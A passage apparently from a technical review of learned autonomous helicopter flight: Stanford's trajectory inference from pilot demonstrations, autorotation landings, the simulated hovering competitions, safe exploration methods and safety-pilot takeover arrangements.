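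Finally, people can add what they already know about the manoeuvre. The program treats such advice as one more noisy measurement. For a flip, the advice was

$$0 = \text{position}(z_t) + \text{noise}$$

as if a sensor had reported at every moment that the pilot intended to be at the same fixed point. The noise term leaves some slack, which the flip needs because no helicopter can turn over without moving at all.

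### Alternating between the path and the timing

The program has to estimate the trajectory, the timing of every attempt and the size of each kind of noise, all from the same recordings. Doing everything at once is very hard, because until the timing is known, any reading might belong to many different moments of the trajectory. With the timing fixed, however, estimating the trajectory is a standard problem, and with the trajectory fixed, so is estimating the timing. The algorithm therefore alternates:

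1. Begin with default noise levels, and stretch every demonstration evenly to the length of the hidden trajectory.
2. With the timing fixed, estimate the hidden trajectory with a Kalman smoother.
3. Update the noise levels to match how far the estimates and the recordings disagree.
4. With the trajectory fixed at its most likely values, find the best timing for each demonstration with dynamic time warping.
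5. Update the probabilities of moving ahead by one, two or three steps, then return to step 2 until the results settle.

A Kalman smoother is a method for tracking something through noisy measurements when a model of its motion is available. It uses the model to predict the next state from the present one and then corrects the prediction with the measurements, giving less weight to whichever source is noisier. Suppose that the model predicts a height of 10 metres with a variance (the expected squared error) of 4. Five aligned demonstrations have an average height of 12 metres, and each has a variance of 5, so their average has a variance of 1. Leaving drift aside, the combined estimate is

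$$\frac{10/4 + 12/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 11.6 \text{ metres}$$

The smoother processes the whole flight this way, then works backward from the end so that later readings also improve earlier estimates.

Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition, where a program has to recognise a word whether the speaker says it quickly or slowly. A recording with only 100 moments has about $10^{47}$ possible timings if each step can be one, two or three, far too many to try. The method instead fills in a table of best scores, $S(j,t)$, for all timings of the first $j$ readings that put reading $j$ at moment $t$:

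$$S(j,t) = \text{fit}(j,t) + \max_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} \big[\, S(j-1,\,t-i) + \log q_i \,\big]$$

The fit is high if reading $j$ resembles the trajectory at moment $t$, and $q_i$ is the probability of a step of size $i$. A table for 100 readings and 200 hidden moments has at most 20,000 entries, and each is computed from only three earlier ones. The group saved more time by filling in only the entries close to the evenly stretched timing. The same timing must apply to all the variables, so a program can't line up the roll angle with one shift and the height with another.

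The algorithm estimates the noise levels by averaging over all plausible trajectories, and picks out the most likely trajectory only at the end. If it chose the trajectory and the noise levels together, it could pick a path that obeyed the crude dynamics model exactly and set that model's noise to zero. The likelihood would then be infinite however badly the path fitted the pilot's flying. But the timing step (step 4) treats the current best trajectory as certain. Abbeel and colleagues therefore have no guarantee that this step improves the quantity they set out to maximise, and rely on the fact that it worked very well in their experiments.

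### A dynamics model for each moment of the manoeuvre

Aligning the demonstrations also helps the program model the helicopter's dynamics. During the first 40 seconds of one routine, the general model mispredicted vertical acceleration by roughly one to two times gravity. These errors occurred at different times in different attempts, but aligning the attempts made them fall at the same points of the manoeuvre, so the program could measure and correct them.

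Once it had the intended trajectory, the group fitted a separate dynamics model for each moment $t$, using all the aligned demonstrations but giving a reading from moment $t'$ the weight

$$W(t') = e^{-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2}$$

The width $\sigma$ was usually between one and two seconds. With $\sigma$ at one second, a reading one second away counts 37% as much as one from the moment itself, and a reading two seconds away counts about 2%. The correction $b_t$ captures only the general model's average error at each point. The local models also capture how the error changes when the helicopter's state or inputs differ slightly from the target, and a controller needs this information to correct deviations.

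These models also partly make up for the lack of data on the air around the rotor. A helicopter that has just flown the first half of a loop will have disturbed the air in much the same way each time, so its progress through the manoeuvre can stand in for the missing measurements. A more refined model would also give extra weight to readings from similar states, but the program would have to fit it during the flight. The controller used its model about 52,000 times a second, which left no time for fitting. Models that depend only on the point in the manoeuvre could be fitted before take-off.

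These models apply only to one manoeuvre, flown close to the intended path. This limitation is less serious because the controller is meant to keep the helicopter on that path. Ross and Bagnell analysed the danger of a policy flying where there is little training data, which is smaller when the data and the policy follow the same route.

### What the pilot and the engineers told the program

The group collected about ten of the pilot's demonstrations of each manoeuvre or routine and gave the algorithm only those it judged reasonably good, typically about five. Whoever makes that selection must already know what a good flight looks like.

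The advice supplied more of the intention. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, the group told the program that the helicopter should stay in place. For the first of its two airshow routines, it added that each loop should lie in a single vertical plane, as should two other manoeuvres, the stall-turn and the split-S. Hurricanes, which are fast backward funnels, should lie in a horizontal plane. Such advice has the form

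$$c = N \cdot \text{position}(z_t) + \text{noise}$$

where $N$ is the direction at right angles to the plane and $c$ sets where the plane is. Abbeel and colleagues compare the rule about staying in place to what an instructor would tell a novice pilot. The workshop abstract describes its purpose more bluntly, as a way to "take out known expert flaws".

The advice matters because combining attempts removes only the errors that differ between them. If five attempts have independent position errors with a typical size of 3 metres, their average is typically wrong by $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.3$ metres. But if the pilot always drifts east, by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 metres, the average is 2.4 metres too far east. You can't tell from the recordings alone that this is a mistake, so someone has to specify that the helicopter was supposed to stay put.

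The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the ones the pilot flew, although the engineers' advice covered only the plane in which the loops should lie. This is good evidence that the method recovers parts of the intended manoeuvre that the engineers didn't specify, at least where the pilot's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

In a master's thesis, *Trajectory Learning for Highly Aerobatic Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Sevaldson (2012) independently tested the algorithm, without giving it advice, on recordings of a pilot flying a foam aerobatic aeroplane. One task was to fly straight and level. The inferred path was closer to a straight line than any of the demonstrations, which supports the Stanford group's claim. However, Sevaldson had chosen the best five demonstrations by looking for stretches where the plane flew as straight as possible, so the selection itself relied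 on human knowledge of the goal.

The pilot flew in an enclosed dome and had to prepare for a left turn at the end of each line. In every recording, the plane therefore began to roll, raised its nose and slowed down, and the algorithm included all of this in the intended manoeuvre. The second task was a vertical hover, in which the plane points its nose at the sky and hangs from its propeller. Its inferred path moved further south than any of the demonstrations, because the position had to agree with the inferred velocity. Sevaldson's equations include neither the drift term nor the advice that the Stanford group used to keep a manoeuvre in place. The thesis covers only inferring the paths, and no computer flew them.

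Sevaldson's results suggest that the algorithm infers only a flyable path that explains what the chosen attempts have in common. This path matches the pilot's intention if the pilot did not make the same mistakes across those attempts.

### The airshows and the tic-toc

The Stanford group used the method for flips, rolls, tic-tocs and two complete airshows, each with more than ten manoeuvres in quick succession. Gavrilets and colleagues had also recorded a pilot's demonstrations for their 2002 flights, but they worked out by hand the target speeds and turning rates and when to change phases. For comparison, the Stanford group included the three manoeuvres from those flights in the first ten seconds of its first airshow.

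The tic-toc is the most persuasive case for inferring a path from demonstrations. Stanford University describes the helicopter as pitching back and forth by about 30 degrees, like a metronome, with its nose up and its tail down. Pitch, thrust, and horizontal and vertical motion all affect each other, so a feasible path is extremely hard to write down. The Stanford group's extensive attempts to fly a tic-toc along hand-drawn paths all failed, but the helicopter flew one on the first attempt with an inferred path.

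In rolls, the spread of the helicopter's position fell from 4.6 metres to about 2.3, and the new controller used less collective, which roughly means less energy. Flips improved in the same two ways. The old flights used a hand-drawn path and one dynamics model for the whole manoeuvre, while the new ones used an inferred path and a separate model for each moment. Coates and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the results support the combination but don't show how much each change contributed.

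On the helicopter's first autonomous flight of the first airshow, its root-mean-square distance from the target path was 3.29 metres. The group added recordings of its autonomous flights to the data and refitted the local models, which reduced the error to 1.75 metres. A computer flies a routine much more consistently than a person does, so its flights provide a lot of data in the region where the model has to be accurate. This is the same loop of flying and refitting as in Abbeel and Ng's 2005 theorem, but without the theorem's guarantee.

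In principle, the new data should also have changed the inferred path, because a path that was flyable under the old model might not be quite flyable under the new one. But inferring the path again took several minutes, while refitting the models took only seconds. A tank of fuel allowed about eight minutes of flying, so the group preferred to keep the old path and make more test flights.

The reward penalised departures from the intended states, control inputs and changes in those inputs. The demonstrations provided a target the helicopter could fly, which did more to make the choice of weights less important than to reveal the right ones. The weights therefore no longer needed the delicate tuning they had required in 2006.

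The results also depended partly on the controller. Twenty times a second, it recalculated the best inputs for the next two seconds, starting from the helicopter's current position and motion. On a calm day, the helicopter completed the second airshow even when the group turned this replanning off, though less accurately. In stronger winds, replanning could be essential. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn through 90 degrees to get back, which a controller computed before the flight could not have done.

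### Better than the expert at what the expert was trying to do

*Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a university press release, reports that the researchers found it hard to define good flying and settled on whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. It also reports that the helicopter learned to fly the routine better and more consistently than Garett Oku, the expert pilot who demonstrated it. Both statements can be true only if the standard is the flight Oku was trying to make, since the helicopter could not outperform him if the standard were what he actually flew. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary on the work in Communications of the ACM, similarly notes that the learned reward defines a much better trajectory than the expert could demonstrate.

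Knowing what a good flip looks like is a different skill from flying one, and most sports coaches can judge a performance better than they can give one. The computer got its goal from Oku, but its precise measurements and fast corrections let it get closer to that goal than he could.

This goes beyond the 2004 theorem, which guaranteed a policy about as good as the expert's. The improvement depends on a stronger assumption, that there is one intended path and that differences between attempts are errors. The assumption suits a rehearsed routine. It would be wrong for a pilot who deliberately flew wider loops on windy days, because the algorithm would average away a sensible adjustment. It also doesn't fit tasks with no fixed path, such as a search. For those, Abbeel and colleagues suggest learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a separate planner string them together, but they don't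 report flying such a system.

Measuring success against an aim is also difficult. The 1.75-metre error is the distance from a path that the algorithm produced and the controller was designed to follow. If the algorithm had inferred Oku's aim incorrectly, the helicopter could have had no error while flying the wrong manoeuvre. Oku never saw that path before flying, so his distance from it would not be a fair measure of his skill either. The drop from 4.6 to 2.3 metres in the rolls avoids this problem because a roll on the spot is meant to stay in place, but it compares two computer controllers, not a computer with a pilot.

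The evidence that the computer flew better than the pilot, Oku, consists of plots and his own opinion. The plots show three of his demonstrations of each task next to one representative autonomous flight, which usually stays closer to the target. Oku agreed that the computer had flown better than he had in his demonstrations. He is the best available authority on what he was trying to do, and he had no obvious reason to favour the computer over himself. But he was only one judge, he had built the group's helicopters, and the group reports no test in which he rated flights without knowing which were autonomous.

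The evidence supports the milder claim, made in the 2008 paper's introduction and the 2010 article, that the helicopter flew as well as the pilot and often better. The 2008 paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in all cases.

### Landing without engine power

For autorotation, the emergency procedure for landing after an engine failure, the group gave the machine a different target from the pilot's. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2008) reported the first autonomous descent and landing by this method in *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter*. As the helicopter sinks, air flowing through the rotor keeps the rotor turning. The pilot then uses the energy stored in the spinning rotor to slow the helicopter just above the ground. If the rotor slows too much on the way down, the controls lose their effect and the helicopter crashes.

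The group divided the manoeuvre into three phases:

- In the glide, the helicopter flies forwards at 8 metres per second and sinks at 5 metres per second, with the rotor at 1,150 revolutions per minute. These were typical values from the pilot's own glides.
- The flare begins 9 metres above the ground. The helicopter pitches back and loses nearly all its speed.
- The landing begins at half a metre. The controller tries to hold the helicopter level and still, and it settles to the ground as the rotor runs down.

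With the engine on, the rotor normally turned at about 1,700 revolutions per minute. It turned more slowly in the glide, and because stored energy grows with the square of the speed, it held only about 46% of its usual energy, which left little margin for error.

Large stick movements would use up some of this energy, so the pilot could not safely make the abrupt inputs that are best for fitting a dynamics model. The group got round this by making the effect of each control in the model proportional to rotor speed, so that a given input has about two thirds as much effect at 1,150 revolutions per minute as at 1,700. They could then use recordings of powered flight for most of the model, and needed recordings of autorotations only for the equation that predicts rotor speed.

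The glide needs only a steady speed as its target, but the flare needs a path. The group took the pilot's best demonstration and slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed. They did not use the slowest flare he had flown, because the safest flare for him was different from the safest one for the computer. The pilot could judge the helicopter's height above the ground more accurately than its sensors could, so he preferred to arrive fast and turn that speed into rotor speed at just the right height. The computer measured the rotor's speed more accurately than he could and held it steady on the way down, so it did not need to arrive so fast.

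The pilot's deeper goal was to land without damage, and he used a fast flare to achieve it given what he could see. A program that inferred his intended flare perfectly would therefore have learned a riskier landing than necessary. The engineers worked this out themselves. An algorithm that estimates a path cannot distinguish a goal from a method that suits one particular pilot.

The helicopter made 25 autonomous landings of this kind, all gentle and without damage. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than the single flights of earlier years. But if the landings are treated as independent trials, the results are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%, and an emergency procedure should ideally fail far less often than that.

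### Chaos without a demonstration of chaos

In the manoeuvre called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about the axis of its main rotor, typically faster than 300 degrees per second. Because of the spin, the same cyclic input tips the helicopter in a different direction from one moment to the next. This made the dynamics too nonlinear for the method that had worked for the airshows.

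The flip depends on the tilt of the disc that the main rotor sweeps out, and that tilt is the same whichever way the nose points. The engineers therefore removed the spin from both the target path and the dynamics model, and the controller calculated how the disc should rotate relative to the ground. A separate calculation converted the result into commands for the spinning helicopter.

That calculation also had to correct for the helicopter's rotation while each command was held. Commands stayed fixed for a twentieth of a second, and at 320 degrees per second the helicopter turned 16 degrees in that time, so a command that was right at the start became less accurate as the helicopter turned. The controller therefore rotated each command by half the angle, 8 degrees, so that it was right in the middle of the interval and the errors before and after roughly cancelled.

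For the manoeuvre called chaos, Abbeel and colleagues took the target path from a pilot's demonstrations of ordinary flips in place and added the spin themselves, setting the controller to keep the helicopter spinning at 320 degrees per second. They showed that the helicopter could sustain the manoeuvre, without comparing it with a pilot's chaos. They hold that in a proper chaos the helicopter's orientation should vary smoothly without ever repeating, but they don't say how closely their flight met that standard.

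## Simulated hovering in the reinforcement learning competitions

The Stanford flights also gave researchers without a helicopter a problem to work on. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, credit Abbeel with contributing a helicopter simulator to a public library of test problems. Several of the annual reinforcement learning competitions used versions of this simulator. Contestants' programs had to make a simulated XCell Tempest, the model the Stanford group flew in 2006, hover in an unknown wind. The organisers supplied the reward, and there was no pilot to learn from, so the competitions mainly tested whether a program could learn without crashing.

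### Squared errors and the price of a crash

Ten times a second, the program receives the twelve numbers that describe the helicopter's state and sets each of the four controls to a value between −1 and 1. An episode lasts ten simulated minutes, or 6,000 decisions. All the state numbers are zero in a perfect hover, and the reward at each step is

$$r = -\sum_i s_i^2$$

A helicopter that is one metre from the target and drifting at half a metre per second therefore loses 1.25 points at that step.

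The simulator declares a crash and ends the episode early if the helicopter strays more than 20 metres from the target, moves faster than 5 metres per second, rotates faster than two turns a second or tilts more than 30 degrees. The program then receives the largest possible penalty for every remaining step. At those limits the penalty is about 1,750 points a step, so a crash at the start of an episode loses about 10 million points. A good policy in the winds of the 2009 competition lost about 216 points in a whole episode, less than a 40,000th of that total. A helicopter hovering motionless 19 centimetres from the target would lose about the same number.

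The simulated helicopter also crashes easily. In *Helicopter Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a student project on the 2014 version of the simulator, Hayat found that random control inputs crashed the helicopter within 0.2 to 0.7 seconds.

*Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes the competition's new way of evaluating programs as an attempt to encourage robust learning methods. For the helicopter, this meant a "generalised" task in which the wind varied between test runs. Each run had a steady horizontal wind with two components, each between −5 and 5 metres per second. The organisers released ten sample winds for practice but kept secret the rule that generated them. They scored each program on 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, with a new wind for each run. Every episode counted towards the score, so mistakes a program made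 while learning lowered its score.

### The winning entry of 2008

Koppejan and Whiteson (2011), in *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters*, describe their winning entry, which did nearly all its learning before the competition. They used neuroevolution, which makes random changes to a population of neural networks, tests the results and keeps the better ones. Each candidate network flew one simulated episode, and its total reward was its score. The search took tens of thousands of episodes and produced a separate policy for each of the ten sample winds.

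It did not start from nothing. The competition software included a baseline controller that never crashed but hovered poorly. It consists of four short formulas, which Hayat lists from the 2014 software. The one for the collective is

$$u = 0.23 + 0.0513\,z + 0.1348\,v_z$$

where $z$ is the helicopter's distance below the target and $v_z$ is the speed at which it is sinking. The constant 0.23 roughly holds the helicopter up. If it is one metre too low and sinking at half a metre per second, the formula raises the collective to about 0.35.

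Koppejan and Whiteson tested how much this starting point helped. They evolved a simple network without hidden units and a larger one whose connections human experts had designed, starting each from either the baseline or scratch, and ran each of the four combinations 100 times. The larger network did best when it started from the baseline. When it started from scratch, most runs eventually did about as well, but a few got stuck at such bad scores that this combination had the worst average. Two methods that evolved the connections as well as their strengths did not improve on the experts' design.

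The larger networks were also safer. None crashed in any of the ten sample winds, although they scored about ten times worse in winds other than the one for which they had evolved. The simple networks often crashed in such winds.

This allowed the entry to fly each of its ten policies for one episode in each competition run and then use the best one for the remaining 990. Six entries completed the test, and only one other avoided crashing altogether. All the other entries lost at least a hundred times as many points as the winner.

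*Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) presents a Madrid team's method for the event, which evolved its policy during the scored runs. The program began with the baseline and allowed only very small changes to it, to reduce the chance of trying a dangerous policy. It matched the winner for about the first third of the test, but it crashed three times in total and finished fourth.

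### Fitting a model to each wind

Choosing among ten ready-made policies is a very limited kind of learning. After the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson developed a program that learned more about the wind it faced. It flew one episode with a safe policy, fitted a dynamics model to the recording, evolved a new policy in that model and used that policy from then on.

They used the Stanford group's equations for the model. These have no term for wind, but a steady wind pushes a hovering helicopter with a nearly constant force, which the constant in each equation can account for. Linear regression found the constants quickly. Fitting the model with evolution instead took about 2,000 evaluations and gave worse results.

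This program did worse than the winning entry because one episode of noisy data did not always give an accurate model. An improved version refitted its model and evolved a new policy after every episode until the policy flew at least as well as the model predicted. In tests on 100 winds, it clearly beat the winning entry. The procedure is close to Abbeel and Ng's 2005 loop, but it uses a safe computer controller instead of a human teacher.

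Its success depended on having the right form of model. The simulator uses the Stanford equations, so apart from the wind and the program's less frequent observations, regression only had to recover the numbers in them. The Stanford group did not have this advantage with a real helicopter.

### One crash in 20,000 episodes

The 2009 competition removed part of this advantage by making the wind rise and fall during each flight, so a constant could no longer account for it. In practice runs, policies that Koppejan and Whiteson evolved in fitted models lost about 448 points per episode. The ready-made policies lost 216 when they did not crash the helicopter, but they now crashed it in about a tenth of the practice runs.

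They therefore combined the two approaches. In each run, the program flew its two most reliable ready-made policies, fitted a model to those flights, evolved three more policies in the model, flew each of them once and kept the best of the five. As a safeguard, a fallback policy took over for the rest of the episode if the helicopter's position exceeded 0.5 m, its velocity 0.5 m/s or its rotation rate 0.5 rad/s along any axis. This policy had evolved in still air and had not crashed in practice.

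Over the first 19 of the 20 test runs, the Madrid team's updated entry lost 85% more points than Koppejan and Whiteson's. In the third episode of the last run, Koppejan and Whiteson's program tried one of the policies from the fitted model. The helicopter got into trouble, and the safeguard switched to the fallback, which failed to recover it. Koppejan and Whiteson lost first place because of that crash, in one of 20,000 episodes.

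Their later tests showed why the safeguard had failed. The program crashed in 1% of runs, but it always detected the danger well before the crash, so they suspected the fallback policy. They had evolved it to hover accurately in still air, not to rescue a helicopter that another policy had left tilting and drifting in a strong wind. When they replaced it with the supplied baseline, which hovered less accurately, the program did not crash in 300 runs. If the crash rate had still been 1%, the chance of that would have been about 5%.

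### Overfitting the evaluation

A high score does not necessarily mean that a program learns well. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argue in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that scores in reinforcement learning are especially prone to this problem because researchers usually have the simulator on which they will report their results. They can keep adjusting a program until it suits that simulator, which builds in knowledge the program was supposed to learn. In the extreme case, a program that contains the best policy from the start will beat every program that has to learn one.

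Their remedy is to draw the test environments at random from a wide range, so that contestants cannot learn through tuning which one their program will face. They use the helicopter's wind as an example. If the range is only a guess about the real world, contestants may tune their programs to that guess, so the organisers should keep the range secret and release only samples from it. This requires a trusted third party and works best for a single event, because the range has to stay secret for as long as researchers want to compare programs.

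To show that such tests can change a conclusion, they compared versions of a learning program on 100 randomly altered variants of each of three standard problems. One version worked out the range of its sensor readings as it ran. It clearly beat a version that used one fixed range for all the variants, and roughly matched a version that was given the correct range for each one. If the test had used a single familiar problem, a designer could have looked up the range, and the ability to adapt would have appeared useless.

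Whether the 2008 winner overfitted depends on what the test was supposed to measure. Whiteson and his co-authors distinguish fitting a program to the intended range of conditions, which is desirable, from fitting it to the test at the expense of performance in those conditions. Preparing ten policies in advance is a sensible way to hover a familiar helicopter in a steady wind, but its success is weak evidence that a program could learn to fly an unfamiliar one. Koppejan and Whiteson concluded that the 2008 task was too narrow, because it was easy to find a policy that was safe in every wind.

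Their defeat in 2009 is a good argument for secret tests. The ten practice winds were misleadingly easy, and the fallback policy looked safe only because they had tested it in those winds.

Koppejan and Whiteson then built a harder version of their own. They varied the constants in the helicopter's equations, typically by about 30%, so that no single policy was safe on every helicopter. The program therefore risked a crash even while gathering data for its first model. For this first flight, they compared policies evolved on the standard helicopter with policies evolved on many randomly altered ones. Averaged over 100 test helicopters, the program did significantly better with the second group, but only if the evolutionary search had concentrated its test flights on candidates whose ranking was still in doubt. When the search divided the same total number of flights equally among the candidates,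 the improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

Bagnell and Schneider had relied on the same idea when they tuned their hovering controller on many models at once. The simulated result supports their choice and suggests that getting the benefit can take a lot of computing.

### Exploring around a safe controller

Other researchers used the hovering task to study how to improve a safe but mediocre controller without crashing. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) began by copying the baseline controller. Their program stored example states along with the action the baseline took in each. In a new state, it used the action from the most similar example.

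A copy trained on 600,000 examples from 100 recorded episodes of the baseline crashed continually as its small errors compounded. García and Fernández solved this by letting the copy fly while it was still learning. Whenever the helicopter reached a state too far from every stored example, the baseline took over and the program stored the baseline's action. This gave the copy examples from the states it reached, much as DAgger does, and fewer than 50,000 were enough for it to hover without crashing.

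The program then tried to improve on the copy by adding small random changes to its actions. If these led to an unfamiliar state, the baseline flew the helicopter until it returned to a familiar one. The program learned only from episodes that scored within about 5% of the best so far, so a bad flight could not make the policy worse.

The amount of random change determined how much risk the program took. García and Fernández ran each setting ten times for 5,000 episodes and compared the results with the Madrid team's method, which had won in 2009. The scores below are averages per episode, including those when the programs were still learning.

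| Method | Points lost per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller alone | 78,000 | none |
| Medium random changes (0.0009) | 36,000 | none |
| Large random changes (0.009) | 15,100 | a few |
| Martín H. and de Lope's method | 14,300 | many more |

With medium changes, the program cut the baseline's losses by more than half without a crash. It needed changes ten times as large to get close to the best score, and these caused some crashes. Another tenfold increase caused more crashes without improving the flying. The method let the user choose how much risk to accept, but it did not remove the conflict between learning and safety.

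The scores are a poor measure of safety, so the comparison depends on García and Fernández's separate count of crashes. A policy that crashed in nearly every episode lost about 109,000 points on average, not much more than the baseline, which never crashed. Under the competition's penalty, a crash halfway through an episode would alone subtract about 5 million points, so either these crashes came very late or the scores did not include the full penalty.

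The method also relies on a good starting controller. When García and Fernández started with a policy that crashed occasionally, the program still learned to hover well but crashed more often while learning. When they started with the policy that crashed in nearly every episode, the program improved but never became good. A state that the baseline flew through safely may also become unsafe if conditions change. In a simulated parking task, they tripled the random disturbance to the car's controls after the copying stage, and the program kept hitting the wall even without exploration. A change in the wind could similarly make a helicopter crash.

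Gehring and Precup tried to make a program cautious without giving it a safe controller. The program tracked the errors in its predictions of future reward for each action in each kind of state, and preferred actions whose consequences it could predict well. Most exploration methods seek out uncertainty instead. In 50 runs on the helicopter task, the cautious version learned significantly faster to stay in the air. It still had to learn from crashes which states were unpredictable, so the method reduces crashes but doesn't prevent them. A strong preference for predictable states can also keep the program from finding the best policy. Both researchers co-authored an entry to the 2013 competition that used the same idea.

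By 2014, the competition's aims included "the unbiased evaluation of algorithms" (Dimitrakakis, Li and Tziortziotis, 2014, *The Reinforcement Learning Competition 2014*). The helicopter simulator now offered ten tasks, and contestants did not know their content. Hayat later set out to train a deep neural network on the simulator without prior knowledge, but first trained it to copy the baseline on a million randomly generated states. The network then learned by trial and error, taking about 500 episodes to settle on a good policy for one of the tasks.

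Hayat also found that the network learned better from a modified reward, $e^{r/r_0}$, than from the official one. The exponential makes all large errors about equally bad, so a few very bad flights no longer dominate the total. Bagnell and Schneider had replaced their quadratic cost for a similar reason.

### Free crashes and real helicopters

Simulation made careful comparisons possible. For example, Koppejan and Whiteson could replace just the fallback policy in their program and repeat the test 300 times. The Stanford group, by contrast, never tested its inferred paths and its local dynamics models separately.

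This large number of flights also limits how far the results apply to a real aircraft. One ten-minute episode is longer than the Stanford helicopter could fly on a tank of fuel, and 5,000 episodes would take about 35 days of continuous flying. Ng and colleagues had less than six minutes of a pilot's flying to build their model from. Even a few crashes in 5,000 episodes might destroy more helicopters than a project can afford.

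The competition reward penalises errors in the helicopter's state but not the use of the controls, so a policy could move every control from one extreme to the other ten times a second without any direct penalty. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues had to increase the penalty for changes in the controls to cure an oscillation that appeared only on the real helicopter. A contestant would never have discovered that problem, because the final test also took place in the simulator.

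The contestants also did not have to work out what good flying is, though this hardly matters for a hover, since staying still is easy to score. Under the 30-degree limit on tilt, every flip and roll would count as a crash, so the task excludes the manoeuvres for which the Stanford group needed demonstrations to find a suitable target. The competition results are therefore evidence about learning quickly from a safe starting point, not about inferring a pilot's intention.

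The safe baseline that learning started from was also a kind of expert. It could supply an action for any state, and it could take over in the middle of a flight and hand back control a tenth of a second later, thousands of times. García and Fernández's method depends on a teacher that can do this, and a human pilot on the ground with a transmitter could not.

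## How crashes were prevented in practice

During the Stanford flights, a human pilot with a transmitter could take control back from the computer at any moment. This safety pilot was the last of several protections. Before a flight, the researchers checked their models and controllers on a computer, and in the air the Stanford program had a simpler controller to fall back on. The helicopter groups wrote about these precautions mostly in footnotes and hardware descriptions, and they didn't measure how much each one contributed.

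### The switch on the transmitter

Most hobby transmitters have a "buddy port", a socket normally used for training new pilots. Abbeel and colleagues connected their flight computer to this port, so the computer took the student's place. While the safety pilot held down a switch, the transmitter sent the computer's commands to the helicopter. When the pilot let go, it sent the pilot's own stick positions instead.

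The Stanford computer flew the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch. The researchers don't explain this choice, but it has a clear advantage over a switch that the pilot presses to take over. A startled pilot may take a moment to find and press that kind of switch, and a pilot who freezes or stumbles may never press it, which leaves the computer in charge.

Small delays in the pilot's reaction matter because the height lost grows with the square of the delay. Suppose a fault makes the helicopter fall freely for $t$ seconds before the pilot reacts, and the pilot can then slow it as quickly as it sped up. The helicopter loses $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ during the delay and the same again while slowing down, or $gt^2$ in total. That is about 2.5 metres for a delay of half a second and nearly 10 metres for a full second.

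The pilot could also take over if the computer program froze or went wrong, because the transmitter controlled which commands were sent. But the switch gave no protection if the transmitter or the radio link failed, since the pilot and the computer shared both.

Letting go returned control to the safety pilot, who then had to fly the helicopter. It responded immediately to the pilot's sticks, wherever they were set. If it was upside down and the collective was still set for an upright hover, the rotor would push it towards the ground with a force equal to its weight. It would then accelerate downwards at twice the rate of free fall and drop 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds. The safety pilot therefore had to follow the whole routine and know at each moment which inputs would save the aircraft. Stanford University's project page lists three successive pilots, the last of whom, Garett Oku, joined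 in November 2006.

The computer also had to detect whether it or the pilot was in control. A second receiver on the ground picked up the transmitter's commands, but these could come from either one. The group therefore had the computer mark its own commands by lengthening the pulse on the channel that sets the gyroscope's operating mode by about 0.05 milliseconds. Hobby radio pulses usually last between one and two milliseconds, so the change was about a twentieth of the range, which was too small to switch the gyroscope's mode but large enough for the ground receiver to detect. While the computer was flying, however, it had no reading of the pilot's stick positions, so it could not warn a pilot whose sticks were in a dangerous position for taking over.

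A newspaper report of a demonstration, *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, seems to contradict this description. Oremus (2008) writes that Oku flew a routine and then "dropped the controls", after which the helicopter steadied itself in a hover and flew its own version. If Oku had let go of the whole transmitter, the switch would have returned control to him. Presumably he let go only of the sticks, or someone else held the switch.

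### When the camera lost the helicopter

Oremus also describes a takeover one Monday in 2008, when shifting clouds caused the tracking camera to lose sight of the helicopter. The computer beeped, the researchers took back control and landed the helicopter safely, and the team waited for the sky to clear.

The group used cameras on the ground because a satellite receiver works well only while its antenna points at the sky, which it doesn't during a flip. Without the cameras, the computer had to work out the helicopter's position from its motion sensors. Small errors in the estimated tilt then quickly became large errors in the estimated position. In *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, Abbeel compares flying a helicopter to balancing a long pole on your palm, which fails without constant feedback. The cameras provided that feedback on the helicopter's position.

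A second controller on the same computer could not have solved this problem, because it would have used the same faulty position data. The human pilot could see the helicopter directly and so could take over without relying on the sensors.

The alarm worked because the computer could detect a missing measurement. In the flight data that Abbeel and colleagues published, the vision system normally reports the uncertainty of its position measurement, but gives a value of 1,000 when it has lost the helicopter. The group warns that the normal values are usually very small and don't reflect the true accuracy. The reported uncertainty could therefore show that the camera had lost the helicopter, but not that it had measured the position badly.

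### Checking the model's error bars

The Berkeley group's helicopter cost about $70,000, so the group had a strong reason to find mistakes before take-off. Ng and colleagues wanted to be reasonably confident that a controller which worked in simulation would be safe in the air. They worried most that their model might underestimate how unpredictable the helicopter was, because a controller trained on gentle simulated disturbances may fail in stronger real ones.

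The model could underestimate the spread of outcomes even if it got the typical size of each error right, because it treated the errors at successive moments as independent, so they would partly cancel. Over two seconds, or 100 steps, independent errors typically add up to about 10 times the size of a single error. But if each error carries over 90% of the one before, as it might in a long gust, the total is typically about 41 times the size of a single error. The predicted spread would then be only about a quarter as wide as the real one.

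To check for this, the group used recordings it had not fitted the model to. It gave the model the helicopter's true state and the pilot's control inputs, had it predict the motion for two seconds, then reset it to the true state and repeated the process. The group drew error bars of two standard deviations around each prediction. If the model is right and its errors follow a bell curve, the real helicopter should be inside the bars about 95% of the time. Ng and colleagues report that it "rarely" went outside them, but they give no percentage.

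Checking the model's predictions over longer periods is a better test than checking only the next fiftieth of a second, because it reveals correlated errors that the shorter check misses. However, the test recordings came from the same kind of piloted flight as the training data, so the test could measure the model's reliability only in conditions like those the pilot had flown in, not in others that a new policy might lead to.

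### Penalties for leaving the data

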